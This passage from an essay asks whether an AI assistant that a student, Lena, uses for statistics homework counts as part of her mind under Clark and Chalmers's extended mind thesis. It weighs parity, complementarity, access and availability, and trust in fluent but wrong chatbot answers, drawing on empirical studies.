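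The parity principle is no better as a test of learning. Suppose Lena has an implant that carries out t-tests. Its work happens in her head, so it passes the parity test at once, but she understands no more statistics than she did before the operation. Learning is a change in what a person can do, whereas the parity principle applies to a process at the time it takes place. Clark and Chalmers point out that removing the outside part of a coupled system lowers the system's competence, just as removing part of the brain would. They take this drop as a sign of how much the outside part contributes, but Lena's tutor could take it as a sign of how much she still has to learn.

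### How alike must the two processes be?

So far, the four jobs have passed because their results resemble the results of thinking. Rupert objects that the processes are too different. He mainly criticizes the comparison between Otto's notebook and ordinary memory, drawing on experiments in which people learn pairs of words.

In one kind of experiment, people learn the names of married couples, then are told that everyone has divorced and remarried and must learn the new couples. The second list takes them longer because their memory of the old pairs interferes. Someone who writes both lists in a notebook doesn't have this problem. In another experiment, some people made up sentences linking pairs of words such as "cow" and "ball", while others read sentences the experimenters had written. Those who made up their own sentences later remembered the pairs better, which psychologists call the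 generation effect. A notebook doesn't show this effect, because what can be read from it is the same whoever composed the sentence.

The clearest example is the serial position effect, people's tendency to recall the first and last items of a memorised list better than those in the middle. *Distributed learning*, a paper on how to educate and assess people together with their tools, uses this effect to argue against parity. If Lena learned a list of 12 rules by heart, she would be more likely to forget the sixth than the first, but all 12 are equally easy to read on her screen.

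Rupert concludes that memory and memory aids are different kinds of thing. Someone could define memory broadly enough to cover both, perhaps as any access to stored information, but he doubts that this category would explain much. By that definition, a man who lived in a library would remember everything in its books. To explain which questions he could answer quickly, we would still have to distinguish the facts he could recall from those he had to look up.

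Defenders of parity reply that Rupert has set the wrong standard. Wheeler accepts that the differences are real but denies that the fine details of human memory decide what counts as cognitive. He compares parity to equality before the law, where neither citizen is the standard for how the other should be treated because the law sets the standard for both. The comparison fits functionalism, the theory that a mental state is defined by the role it plays, not by what it is made of. On this theory, a Martian with a very different brain could still remember things, even if its memory showed no serial position effect. The philosopher Mark Rowlands likewise thinks that critics have almost certainly misread the principle as a test of similarity.

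This reply preserves the parity principle but makes it less useful. Wheeler's approach requires an account of what makes something part of a cognitive system, wherever it is, before anyone can check whether a notebook or an assistant qualifies. The parity principle does not provide one. On this point, Wheeler's defence is close to Rupert's conclusion that philosophers need another mark of the cognitive.

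Lena's tutor has reason to care about the differences Rupert points out even if Wheeler is right about the mind. The generation effect suggests that Lena will remember a rule better if she works it out and the assistant only stores it than if the assistant composes it. The stored list would look the same either way, and describing it coarsely as "memory" leaves out a difference that affects what she learns.

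An AI assistant is only partly like a notebook. Sutton, in *Exograms and Interdisciplinarity*, notes that entries in a notebook are separate and do nothing until someone reads them, whereas memories in the brain may blend and interfere with one another. Lena's saved list is like the notebook. But the assistant's model stores what it learned in training across the connections of a neural network, which is closer to how some theories suppose the brain stores memories. The model might therefore do better than Otto's notebook on a strict test of likeness to the brain, though Lena had no part in storing the material it would use.

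### Tools that do what the brain cannot

Sutton himself does not require tools to resemble the brain in order to extend the mind. He distinguishes a first wave of arguments for the extended mind, based on parity, from a second wave based on complementarity, in which tools extend the mind by doing what the brain does badly or not at all. He quotes Clark's description of outside resources as "alien but complementary to the brain's style of storage and computation". Paper, for example, is useful for long calculations because it keeps a stable record of the figures, which memory does not do well. On this view, Otto's notebook is a special case because it stands in for a memory he has lost.

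Sutton's example is Evelyn Tribble's study of acting companies in Shakespeare's London. Between 1594 and 1597, a leading actor such as Edward Alleyn had to master about 71 roles, more than 50 of them new. Each actor received a script with little more than his own lines and very brief cues, rather than the whole play. A sheet that probably hung on a wall listed the entrances but not the exits. These papers seem hopelessly incomplete to modern scholars who expect them to contain the play. Tribble argues that they worked because they held so little, and the actors could rely on the stage, the verse and each other for the rest. The sheet on the wall could help Alleyn without resembling what was in his head.

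In *Cognitive Integration*, Menary (2007) takes the related view that manipulating things outside the body that carry information, such as written symbols, is itself part of thinking. He adds that inner and outer processes complement each other, and that people need to know the norms for handling the symbols. In *Attacking the bounds of cognition*, he complains that critics such as Rupert wrongly assume his view depends on a weak form of the parity principle. It depends instead on how closely the inner and outer processes work together.

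The difference between the two waves shows up when Lena's assistant does something she could never do. There are about 138 billion ways to divide 40 plants into two groups of 20. Suppose Lena asks the assistant to run a permutation test, shuffling her plants between the groups 10,000 times and counting how often the means differ by at least 1.3 cm in either direction. It finds 480 such shuffles (an invented result), which gives a p of 0.048, close to the 0.047 from the t-test.

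If parity requires detailed likeness, the shuffling fails, because nobody thinks by making 10,000 random rearrangements in about a second. A test this strict would exclude nearly everything that makes the assistant worth using. If only the broad role matters, the shuffling probably passes, since the implant in Clark and Chalmers's example is also faster than an ordinary brain, but a test this loose would let in nearly everything the assistant does. This verdict also has much less support than the one about mental arithmetic, which we are confident about because we do mental arithmetic in our own heads. We have no such experience of shuffling at this speed.

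Complementarity suits such a tool better because it focuses on what each side contributes. Lena may have seen that if the groups did not really differ, the labels on the plants would be interchangeable. She may have chosen to compare means, and she may know how to interpret 480 in 10,000. If so, her understanding and the assistant's speed complement each other, and neither would have produced the result alone. But if she pasted in the data and copied out the conclusion, she did hardly any thinking for the assistant to complement.

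Menary's version is more demanding still. Lena manipulates the figures herself when she does long multiplication on paper, and she has to follow rules in doing so, but the assistant does nearly all the manipulating when it runs the test. Menary's argument therefore applies more easily to a student who reworks the assistant's code or corrects its draft than to one who only types a request.

*Distributed learning* offers a way to describe such differences by degree. Information may flow one way, as from a map to a traveller, two ways, as when someone writes an appointment in a diary and looks it up later, or back and forth in many cycles that each depend on the last, as when someone writes an article. The paper treats this flow as one of several dimensions of integration, and counts a tool as part of a cognitive system when the integration is dense and as a mere support when it is shallow.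 Copying an answer is close to reading a map, while a conversation in which each of Lena's questions builds on the last reply is closer to writing an article.

The paper sets no threshold for density. Another weakness of complementarity is that supporters of the embedded view can also agree that tools are useful because they differ from brains, and can describe the permutation test in exactly the same way. Because Sutton and Menary do not rely on likeness, they cannot use the simple argument that equal processes deserve equal treatment. They must instead show that close cooperation can make the assistant part of Lena's thinking, which critics deny. Complementarity still gives the tutor a better guide to the homework, because it requires someone to find out what Lena contributed, which the parity test does not.

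## Testing whether the assistant is there when needed

The parity test can't show whether a process belongs to Lena or to someone else. To settle that, Clark and Chalmers look at how closely a person and a tool are tied together. They pick out four features of Otto's use of his notebook, the coupling conditions:

1. Constant use: when the notebook would be relevant, Otto rarely acts without consulting it.
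2. Easy access: the information in it is directly available to him without difficulty.
3. Automatic endorsement: when he looks something up, he accepts it without checking.
4. Past endorsement: he consciously accepted the information at some earlier time, and it is in the notebook because he did.

Clark and Chalmers are unsure whether past endorsement is necessary. Perhaps people can acquire beliefs through subliminal perception or memory tampering, without ever consciously accepting them. In a footnote, they mention that one could drop this condition and treat constant use as a fact about what Otto is now disposed to do, so that his history would no longer matter. They are confident only that the other three conditions play a crucial role.

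The list has no fixed threshold. Clark and Chalmers think the word "belief" gradually applies less well as a case loses these features. In intermediate cases, there may be no definite answer, or the answer may depend on the standards of the context in which someone asks. Both kinds of endorsement concern trust, which needs separate treatment. Constant use concerns whether Lena turns to the assistant, and easy access concerns whether it is available when she does.

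### Habit and ease

Constant use depends on the person's habits. Clark and Chalmers compare Otto with the owner of a Filofax, a loose-leaf personal organiser. An owner who rarely acts on something it covers without opening it is in much the same position as Otto, but one who often acts without it, or says "I don't know" when it contains the answer, has a weaker claim to believe what is written there. Lena opened her list of rules before answering her tutor in December. If she opens it whenever she has to choose a test, she resembles Otto. If she opens it for homework but says "I'm not sure" in seminars, the list is more like a reference book.

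Access can be easy without being fast. Clark and Chalmers imagine Inga's friend Lucy, whose memory is poorly connected to the rest of her mind. Lucy recalls the museum's address less efficiently than Inga but still believes that the museum is on 53rd Street. They would hesitate to say she believes it only if she struggled to recall the address, with mixed results, or needed a psychotherapist to bring it out. By that standard, Lena's list qualifies because she can open it in seconds. A rule somewhere in three months of conversations may not qualify if she has to rephrase her request several times before the assistant finds it.

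In 1998 Clark and Chalmers thought the Internet would probably fail several of their criteria, except for someone unusually reliant on computers, skilled with them and trusting. Such a person is no longer unusual on a university course. Clark and Chalmers were more willing to accept certain files on a person's own computer. Lena's saved list in the AI assistant resembles a personal file, while an explanation the assistant composes on request resembles a page she has found online.

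The access conditions also matter more for beliefs than for single pieces of reasoning. Clark and Chalmers imagine future brain modules, such as one for extra short-term memory, that people plug in only when they need them. They argue that while a module is plugged in, its processing is as cognitive as if it had always been there. On this view, the assistant's calculation of t could be part of Lena's reasoning one evening even if she can't rely on having the assistant the next day. But to say that she believes the rules on her list while it is closed, we need to know that she can usually open it.

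### Seven dimensions of integration

The philosopher Richard Heersmink asks how closely a person and a tool are integrated, rather than whether the tool qualifies as part of the mind. *Dimensions of integration in embedded and extended cognitive systems* (Heersmink, 2015) describes eight dimensions along which this integration can vary. *Distributed learning* keeps seven of them. It omits transformation, the way that using a tool changes the user's brain and skills, because Heersmink came to see this more as a change that occurs in learning to use a tool than as a measure of integration.

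That omission matters to a teacher. Heersmink's own example of transformation is a person who uses a map to get around a city until they no longer need it. Lena's tutor hopes the same will happen with the t-test, but a tool could score highly on all seven remaining dimensions without this happening.

The table applies the seven dimensions to four tools that Lena might use for statistics. The ratings are judgements about typical use and could differ for another student.

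| Dimension | Her own notebook | Calculator | Search engine | AI assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information flow: which way information moves, and how often | Two-way: she writes a rule down and reads it later | Two-way: figures go in and a result comes out | Two-way: a query goes in and a list of pages comes out | Reciprocal when each question builds on the last reply; two-way when she pastes in an exercise and copies the answer |
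| Accessibility: how easily she can get at the tool | High: it needs no power or network, though she has to bring it | High: it is small and works offline until the battery runs out | Medium to high: any phone will do, but she needs a connection | Medium: she needs a device, a connection, a working service and some unused allowance |
| Durability: how lasting and frequent the relationship is | High: she uses it throughout the course | Medium: she uses it repeatedly, but only for arithmetic | High: she uses it most days, on many subjects | High so far: she has used it since October, but the company can end the relationship |
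| Trust: how far she takes the information to be true | High: she wrote it herself | High: she expects errors only from pressing the wrong key | Mixed: she trusts a university's page more than a forum | Mixed: she may accept a fluent reply at once or check every line |
| Procedural transparency: how little she has to think about operating the tool | High: she turns to the right page out of habit | High for sums, lower for statistical functions she seldom uses | High: typing a query is routine | High for getting an answer, lower for getting a hint that leaves the work to her |
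| Informational transparency: how easily she can interpret what she gets | High: the notes are in her own words | Medium: she can read 2.06, but has to know what t means | Mixed: some pages suit beginners and others assume a degree | Fairly high: she can ask for a simpler version, though she may still misunderstand it |
| Personalisation: how far the tool fits her in particular | High: she chose everything in it | Low: anyone's calculator would do | Medium: past searches can affect the ranking of pages | High if it stores her rules and conversations, low if it starts afresh each time |

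The assistant matches or beats the notebook on information flow and personalisation, but is clearly worse on accessibility. These comparisons don't give an overall verdict, because Heersmink says that his dimensions are not necessary and sufficient conditions, and he refuses to rank them. Another philosopher, Robert Clowes, suggested that transparency and trust are central, at least for external memory. Heersmink replied that focusing on some dimensions would lead people to overlook the others.

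The dimensions aren't ranked, but they affect one another. Heersmink points out that people can hardly form a lasting relationship with a tool they can't easily reach, and that the more they use a tool, the more likely they are to adapt it to themselves. Poor access can therefore lower the ratings on other dimensions too. If Lena's assistant were often unavailable, she would have less reason to keep her list of rules there.

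A single column for accessibility may also hide differences between the assistant's uses. Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues (2024), in *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models*, classify the models behind chatbots as multifunctional cognitive artifacts, tools that help with many kinds of thinking. One accessibility rating for a calculator covers nearly everything Lena does with it. But during an outage, her assistant might still display a list saved on her phone while being unable to explain any of the rules on it.

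### What can cut a student off

Van de Mosselaer (2026), in *The AI-extended student mind*, reports that some students call ChatGPT an extension of their mind because it is so available and responsive. In a trial lecture for prospective students, Van de Mosselaer, who teaches philosophy at Tilburg University, recalled her fourth-grade teacher's warning that she wouldn't always have a calculator with her. She then took her smartphone out of her pocket and said her teacher had apparently been wrong.

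Most AI assistants run on a company's computers, so unlike a phone's calculator, they need a connection. This is the basis of the availability objection, which holds that a resource other people can switch off is too unreliable to be part of Lena's mind. Any digital tool can run out of battery or develop software faults. Heersmink notes that a paper diary has neither problem, although a diary stored online survives the loss or theft of a phone. Assistants are also subject to company outages and usage limits. Some models or features are available only to subscribers, so two students with identical habits could have different levels of access because one of them pays.

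Examination rules can take the assistant away even when the service is working well. These rules vary, and *Distributed learning* discusses students in Denmark who used the Internet during examinations. A student could therefore have access to her assistant in one examination hall and lose it in another. Such a ban plainly reduces access, whether or not examiners should impose it.

Governments can also cut off access to an assistant. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent a letter telling Anthropic, which makes the Claude assistant, to shut down its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those it employed (Cody, 2026, *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*). Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality in real time, so it shut the models down for everyone. The government lifted the controls nearly three weeks later, after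 Anthropic had agreed to further safeguards, and users were due to start regaining access on 1 July (Moon, 2026, *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*).

The shutdown may have affected students, since Fable 5 was the publicly accessible version of Mythos 5 (Brennan Center, 2026). Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticised the government for acting after the model was already in use, which caused uncertainty and disruption for customers everywhere. Users who had arranged their work around Fable 5 could not have prevented the shutdown by paying more or managing their usage better.

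A second intervention that month restricted access to models that students had not yet come to rely on, so it broke no existing habit. According to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that, under government pressure, it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of government-vetted organisations. To support the availability objection, a case must involve people losing something they already use, as they did when Fable 5 was withdrawn.

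Even that case is weaker evidence than it looks, because the shutdown lasted 19 days, about 5% of a year, and Cody observes that comparable capabilities remained available elsewhere. A student who only wanted help with a t-test could have used another company's assistant. Clark and Chalmers had already answered the worry that someone could take Otto's notebook away. They replied that a surgeon could tamper with Inga's brain, and the mere possibility doesn't deprive her of her beliefs. Critics therefore have to show that students actually lose access often enough to matter.

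### When the assistant changes

A student who switches to another assistant regains access, but the new assistant may not have her list of rules and may explain the same test differently. Even so, she would count as fully connected again in an availability figure.

An assistant can also change while she keeps using the same service, because the company may replace the model, alter its instructions or remove a feature. The address in Otto's notebook stays 53rd Street until he or somebody else changes it. Heersmink similarly contrasts textbooks and sticky notes, whose contents are fairly stable, with phones and tablets, whose contents change all the time. He describes an Australian television advertisement in which a parent shops from a list on a smartphone while a child at home adds treats to it. The parent can read the list throughout, but it is no longer the list they wrote.

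Clark and Chalmers ask whether Otto would believe new information someone had planted in his notebook, and they decline to give a general answer. If belief requires past endorsement, he wouldn't, because he never accepted the information. If it doesn't, a company could in principle change Lena's beliefs overnight by editing her saved list.

Bye and Kuhlmann (2026), in *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism*, give two examples of changes on a much larger scale. OpenAI's decision to retire GPT-4o in 2026 affected an estimated 800,000 users and provoked a public backlash. In China, major platforms responded to new rules on humanlike AI by removing their companion features, which cut millions of users off from their accumulated interactions. The paper is about how institutions treat people who object to such losses, not about extended minds, and many of these users valued the models as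 company. Still, the cases illustrate two different losses a student could face. Retiring a model takes away a particular way of responding, even if the service and its saved notes remain. Removing accumulated interactions takes away the record itself, which is closer to destroying the notebook.

Suppose Lena's assistant used to choose the pooled t-test by default, and after an update it chooses the non-pooled version, which is arguably an improvement. The next week she pastes in data from two groups with different sizes and standard deviations, and gets a different p-value than she would have before the update. She still has the same access to the assistant. But anyone who claimed in November that its way of choosing tests was part of her thinking would now have to say that her thinking changed without her learning, forgetting or noticing anything.

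Defenders can reply that biological memory changes too, often without anyone noticing. Clark and Chalmers allow that Otto may slightly modify entries in his notebook from time to time, so change alone does not disqualify the assistant. But it does weaken the claim that Lena has a stable standing belief, especially about things the assistant works out afresh each time she asks. The claim is stronger for her saved list, as long as nobody edits it.

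### How much disconnection is too much?

Otto showers without his notebook and can't read it in the dark. Clark and Chalmers think his belief survives these interruptions, because nobody says Inga's belief disappears when she is asleep or drunk, even though her brain has temporarily lost some of its capacities. They require the information to be "easily available in most relevant situations".

This reply works for an outage at three in the morning. It is less convincing for a closed test, because Inga usually sleeps when she has no use for the museum's address, whereas Lena needs her rules during a statistics test. Clark and Chalmers acknowledge that there might be a problem if Otto's notebook were often unavailable when its information would be useful, since the information could not then guide his actions as a belief does.

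To apply their standard, someone has to decide which situations are relevant and how much each one counts. Suppose that Lena needs help with statistics on 200 occasions during the year, and that on 40 of them she can't use the assistant. Outages account for 6, usage limits for 14 and closed tests for 20. All these figures are invented. She has access on 160 of the 200 occasions:

160 / 200 = 80%

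That surely counts as "most" relevant situations. Excluding the closed tests, she has access on 160 of 180 occasions, or 89%.

Now suppose that the closed tests carry 60% of her grade. The assistant is then available for work worth only 40% of her grade, assuming that she can wait out any outage or usage limit and finish her coursework later. If she can't wait, the figure falls to about 36%, because the assistant is unavailable on 20 of the 180 coursework occasions. The tests are only a tenth of all occasions, but each one counts 13.5 times as much towards her grade as a coursework occasion.

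A paid plan would make little difference to this result. If it removed all 14 interruptions caused by usage limits, her availability by count would rise from 80% to 87%, but the closed tests would still make up 60% of the grade.

Weighting by grades is open to dispute. The university chose both the weights and the ban, so it would be circular for an examiner to exclude the assistant and then cite its poor availability as proof that it was never part of Lena's mind. If a museum confiscated notebooks at the door, that would not show that Otto had no beliefs about art. Weights based on Lena's later career might also favour the assistant, if her employer lets her use it every day. On the other hand, Clark and Chalmers's criterion is whether something is available to guide action, whatever the reason for its absence, and the list guides nothing Lena does during a closed test.

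The two percentages can therefore both be right. Clark and Chalmers allow the answer in borderline cases to vary with the context, so a tutor could say that Lena believes the rules on her list when she is doing coursework, but decline to say so when explaining her test results. Anyone who wants a single answer for all purposes must defend a particular set of weights.

### Who starts the exchange?

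Otto's notebook is available when he needs it, and he also decides when to open it. Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) explore this second point in *ChatGPT, extended*, using a language model with an external memory. (Clark is the Andy Clark who invented Otto with Chalmers.) Their system, Digital Andy, answers questions about Clark's philosophy using a database of 58 of his publications, which total nearly a million words.

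When someone types a question into the Digital Andy app, the app has it converted into a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning. The app compares this list with the lists for passages in the database and retrieves the closest matches. It then sends the passages and the question to a GPT model from OpenAI, which writes the answer. Engineers call this technique retrieval-augmented generation.

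The model's database resembles Otto's notebook, but Otto looks things up himself because he wants to go to the museum, whereas the model only receives passages that the app has fetched. Smart and colleagues call this the agency problem. Every exchange begins and ends with the app, so they see no clear reason to treat the app as part of the model's extended system rather than the model as part of the app's. They conclude that Digital Andy is not an extended system, though according to a note, the three disagree about how much the problem matters and the view in the text is Smart's. Newer models that initiate their own searches would avoid the problem.

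Lena usually has no such problem, since she notices that she is stuck, asks a question and uses the reply. Smart and colleagues observe that in the cases philosophers normally discuss, a person starts a process that then affects that person. If Lena pastes in an exercise and copies the answer into her homework without reading it, she meets the first requirement but hardly the second, because her thinking about statistics stays much as it was.

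Assistants that act unprompted raise the opposite problem. If Lena completes a revision quiz she never asked for, it may well affect her thinking, but she did not start the exchange. Smart and colleagues discuss a similar case in which a helper, George, looks things up for Otto. They think the information might still count as part of Otto's extended mind if George acts at Otto's request or watches him to anticipate what he will need. People also remember things without trying to, so it would be odd to require Lena to start every exchange.

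Lena's tutor may still want to know whether she or the assistant first pointed out the problem with the samples. The chat log shows this. Realising that two samples are too small and skewed for the usual test is part of knowing statistics, and if the assistant always raises the issue first, Lena may never find out whether she would have spotted it.

### Does it matter if she could have done without?

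Smart and colleagues found another difference between Digital Andy and Otto when they turned off retrieval. They asked the model 20 questions under four conditions, two with retrieval and two without. Without retrieval and with only a standard instruction to be helpful, the model took "Who is Otto?" as a question about a Germanic name. When they told it to answer as Andy Clark, still without the database, it correctly identified the man with the notebook. It had evidently learned some of Clark's work in training, so part of the database was redundant. Otto, by contrast, presumably can't remember the address without his notebook.

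To test whether this redundancy problem is serious, they imagine that Inga has a notebook. She remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street but looks it up anyway and goes where the notebook directs her. They see no reason to treat her use of the notebook differently from Otto's just because she had an alternative. Similarly, if working on paper is ever extended thinking, it still is when someone works out 777 × 999 on paper but might have managed it mentally. The case would be different if Inga read the entry but ignored it and relied on her memory, because the notebook would not have guided her.

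Digital Andy used at least some of what it retrieved. When asked about Clark's cat, Lolo, the model could answer if the app supplied short paragraphs from the database, one of which mentioned her by name. It failed when the app supplied longer sections that didn't mention the cat, and when it had no database.

So an assistant could be part of Lena's thinking even when she doesn't need it. Suppose her list has 12 rules and by December she can recall nine of them without looking (these figures are again invented). If she still opens the list and follows it every time, the argument about Inga applies to all 12. But the more rules she knows, the more often she is likely to answer without opening the list, and then she no longer meets the condition of constant use. The two results are compatible because Smart and colleagues judge a particular occasion when someone uses a tool, whereas constant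 use is a condition on what a person believes between occasions.

A teacher has much more reason than a philosopher to care about redundancy. Lena has learned the nine rules she could recall without the list, so in a closed test she would be missing only three of the 12. The teacher can't tell which three from the chat log, because it looks the same whether Lena needed the list, was confirming what she already knew, or read the rule and then followed her own judgement.

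## Testing whether the assistant can be trusted as notes and calculators are

Two of the coupling conditions concern trust in a tool. Automatic endorsement means accepting information from the tool without checking it, and past endorsement means having accepted that information earlier. If Lena reads a rule on her list but follows her own judgement instead, she hasn't endorsed the rule.

### Notes, sums and unwritten replies

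Lena's saved list does well on both conditions. She worked out each rule, accepted it and saved it, and she now applies the rules without deriving them again. Little else she gets from the assistant has this history. When she asks what a p of 0.047 means, the reply doesn't exist until she asks for it, so she can't have accepted it earlier. Clark and Chalmers ask whether someone believes the contents of a page in front of them before reading it, and leave the question open. Lena has an even weaker claim to believe the assistant's future replies, because they haven't been written yet.

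A calculator doesn't meet the condition of past endorsement either. Lena had never accepted that 1.3 / 0.632 is about 2.06 until she pressed the keys. She is still right to trust the result, because a calculator does the same few operations in the same way every time. Wrong answers usually come from pressing the wrong key, and she can find most of these slips by entering the calculation again. Trust can therefore be sensible without past endorsement, as long as she has some idea of how often a tool goes wrong and what its mistakes look like. The assistant differs from the calculator in this respect.

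### Mistakes that read like good answers

A slip on a calculator often produces an absurd number, but an assistant's wrong explanation can read as well as a right one. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) lists kinds of fluent but false output in academic work, including citations to nonexistent authors, invented statistics, incorrect explanations of complex concepts and flawed code. In *Doom Researching* (2026), a conceptual paper with no new data, Adhikari suggests that users can mistake this fluency for truth or depth.

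*Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) examined AI feedback on statistics exams and sorted the errors by how easily students could spot them. If the feedback rejects "0.30€" because the model answer is "30 cents", the student may be annoyed but will probably realise that she was right. The researchers worried more about convincing but wrong explanations, because these "silently" introduce incorrect concepts. Six pieces of feedback treated Pearson's and Spearman's correlations as equally suitable and left out that Spearman's also works for ordinal data, such as rankings. The researchers note that many of the faulty explanations were incomplete rather than plainly false. A student could check every sentence in one of these and still miss the error.

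Error rates also vary widely between tasks. KQED, a public broadcaster in California, described a 2024 study in which ChatGPT got 29% of statistics questions wrong. When the researchers had it answer each question several times and compared the answers, the rate fell to 13%, and errors in basic algebra fell from 25% to zero. Models have improved greatly since then, but their remaining errors can still be hard to predict. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash on questions about small visual details in films. All three failed on the hardest question, about the vehicle a character drives, but they were often right on the others, so someone who had seen only the right answers would have had little warning.

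### How often people accept a wrong answer

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Some participants could consult a chatbot running on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, always with a short explanation.

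In the first experiment, with 359 participants, those with the chatbot consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its right answers 92.7% of the time and its wrong answers 79.8% of the time. People without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with it solved 71.0% when its answer was right and 31.5% when its answer was wrong. They were more confident than people without it (77% against 65%), although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

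The 79.8% figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have reached the same tempting answer by themselves. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% measures the harm better, though it includes puzzles on which people never opened the chatbot.

In the third experiment, some participants earned a small bonus for each right answer and found out after each puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% for the other participants. They also followed its right answers slightly more often, so they had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones rather than just more suspicious. But they still accepted more than half of the wrong answers, and Lena seldom finds out so quickly whether a reply was right.

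Marcoccia and colleagues asked instead whether people with an AI still admit that they don't know. Their five experiments, with 3,132 participants, used a weaker model that got nearly all the film questions wrong. Participants could always decline to answer. In one experiment, people without the AI declined 44% of the time, compared with 3% for people with it. In another, access to the AI cut the share of right answers from 28% to 10% but raised average confidence from about 30 to 76 out of 100. When participants gained 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one, those with the AI did better, but they were still right only 17% of the time. Showing the advice automatically rather than on request had much the same effect on people's willingness to decline.

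These results are a problem for the coupling conditions. Clark and Chalmers count it against an organiser if its owner often says "I don't know" about things written in it. The participants with the AI almost never said this, so in that respect they were like Otto, even though most of what they accepted was false.

Both sets of experiments made errors far more common than they would be in Lena's homework, so the experiments show how people respond to wrong answers, not how often they meet them. Li, Song and colleagues (2025) came closer to her situation in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*. According to the Stevens Institute of Technology, they built a chatbot to teach introductory statistics and programmed it to make some errors to see whether learners would notice. In their follow-up, *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*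 (2026), the researchers say learners often miss such errors because they trust the chatbot too much, have too much to keep track of or care more about short-term gains.

Students miss errors even when their assignment is to find them. *VArsity* (2025) reports on 30 power engineering students who examined a solution by ChatGPT o1 that contained three errors. Eleven students found all three, five found two, seven found one and seven found none. On average, students found 56% of the errors.

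The figures in Ren (2026), *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, contradict one another, so the study deserves little weight until someone explains the discrepancy. It reports that undergraduates in China who consulted GPT-5.4 accepted 62.4% of its wrong recommendations, but only 39.7% if they first had to answer three questions about their reasons. The students who weren't asked the three questions agreed with the chatbot on 59% of tasks, and it was right on 66.3%. Together, these figures mean that at most 51% of those students' final answers could have been right, yet the paper reports 72.4%.

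### Five wrong answers in a hundred

If 5 of every 100 answers Lena gets from the assistant are wrong and she accepts them all, she acquires five false beliefs. She acquires one if she catches 80% of the errors, and four if she catches 20%. These rates are invented, but 20% is close to what Shaw and Nave found. Across their three experiments, people who received a wrong answer rejected it and solved the puzzle themselves 19.7% of the time. With a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle, they did so 6.2% of the time.

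Errors matter more when each step depends on the last. If an analysis has ten steps and the assistant gets each one right 95% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all ten are right is 0.95^10, or about 60%. The table also shows how much Lena's checking would help if she corrected every error she caught.

| Share of errors Lena catches | False beliefs from 100 answers | Chance that all ten steps are right |
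|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 60% |
| 20% | 4 | 66% |
| 80% | 1 | 90% |

In practice, the steps of an analysis are seldom independent. An assistant that misunderstands the design of a study may get several steps wrong for that reason, while one that understands it may get every step right.

Lena can also make the opposite mistake and reject a right answer. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people rejected 20.2% of the chatbot's wrong answers and 7.3% of its right ones. At those rates, Lena would reject about one of her five wrong answers and seven of her 95 right ones, so most of the answers she rejected would be right. General suspicion is a poor substitute for being able to tell which answers are wrong.

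### Why catching an error takes knowledge

Suppose one group of Lena's plants received fertiliser and the other did not. The t-test gave a p of 0.047, and the assistant tells her there is therefore a 95.3% chance that the fertiliser works. The subtraction is correct (1 − 0.047 = 0.953), and the claim is consistent with her evidence of a difference. The rough estimate that exposed the wrong values of t in her earlier homework would not catch this mistake, because both t and p are right.

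To see the mistake, Lena has to remember that the test calculates p on the assumption that the fertiliser has no effect. She can't get the chance that the fertiliser works from p alone, because that chance also depends on how plausible the fertiliser was before the test. Imagine that students test 100 fertilisers, of which 10 work, and get a p below 0.05 for 8 of those 10. They will also get a p below 0.05 for 5% of the 90 that don't work, or about 4.5. Only 8 of the 12.5 results below 0.05, or 64%, would come from fertilisers that work.

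A single figure for how many errors Lena catches is therefore misleading. She might catch 80% of arithmetic slips and never notice this misreading, however carefully she read. Doing the exercise herself first might not reveal it either. One of the students in *VArsity* worked through the problem without looking at ChatGPT's output, got the same wrong answer and was unsure what to do next.

### The endorsement dilemma

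Lena seems to face a dilemma. If she accepts the assistant's answers automatically, as Otto does his notebook's entries, she takes in the assistant's errors, but if she checks everything, she reasons well and no longer meets the condition of automatic endorsement. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, conclude that a language model is "consulted, not extended" when it is used well.

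Accepting the assistant's errors is bad for Lena's statistics, but it doesn't count against the extended mind thesis. On Clark and Chalmers's account, Twin Otto's mistaken entry was still one of his beliefs. An assistant that gave Lena false beliefs could likewise be part of her mind.

Checking threatens the thesis mainly as a claim about beliefs, which is what the coupling conditions are for. People check long multiplication on paper, and nobody concludes that the working wasn't part of their thinking. Lena could check the assistant's value of t in the same way. The dilemma is hardest to escape for the claim that she already believes whatever the assistant would tell her.

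### Staying alert without checking everything

Defenders can reply that automatic trust need not be blind. People usually accept their memories without checking them, unless something seems wrong. Otto would presumably hesitate if his notebook put the museum on 530th Street. In *The Inga-Otto Thought Experiment*, an online discussion among philosophers, one contributor cites psychological research suggesting that people accept thoughts by default and need effort to override them. On this view, Lena meets the condition if she normally accepts the assistant's answers but stays alert to signs of error.

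This describes trust in memory well, but it helps Lena only if she can notice the signs. Shaw and Nave's third experiment suggests that people often can't. Participants rated their confidence after every puzzle. A rating 10 points higher went with 22% greater odds that their answer was right, but on average they were about as confident when the chatbot's answer was wrong as when it was right.

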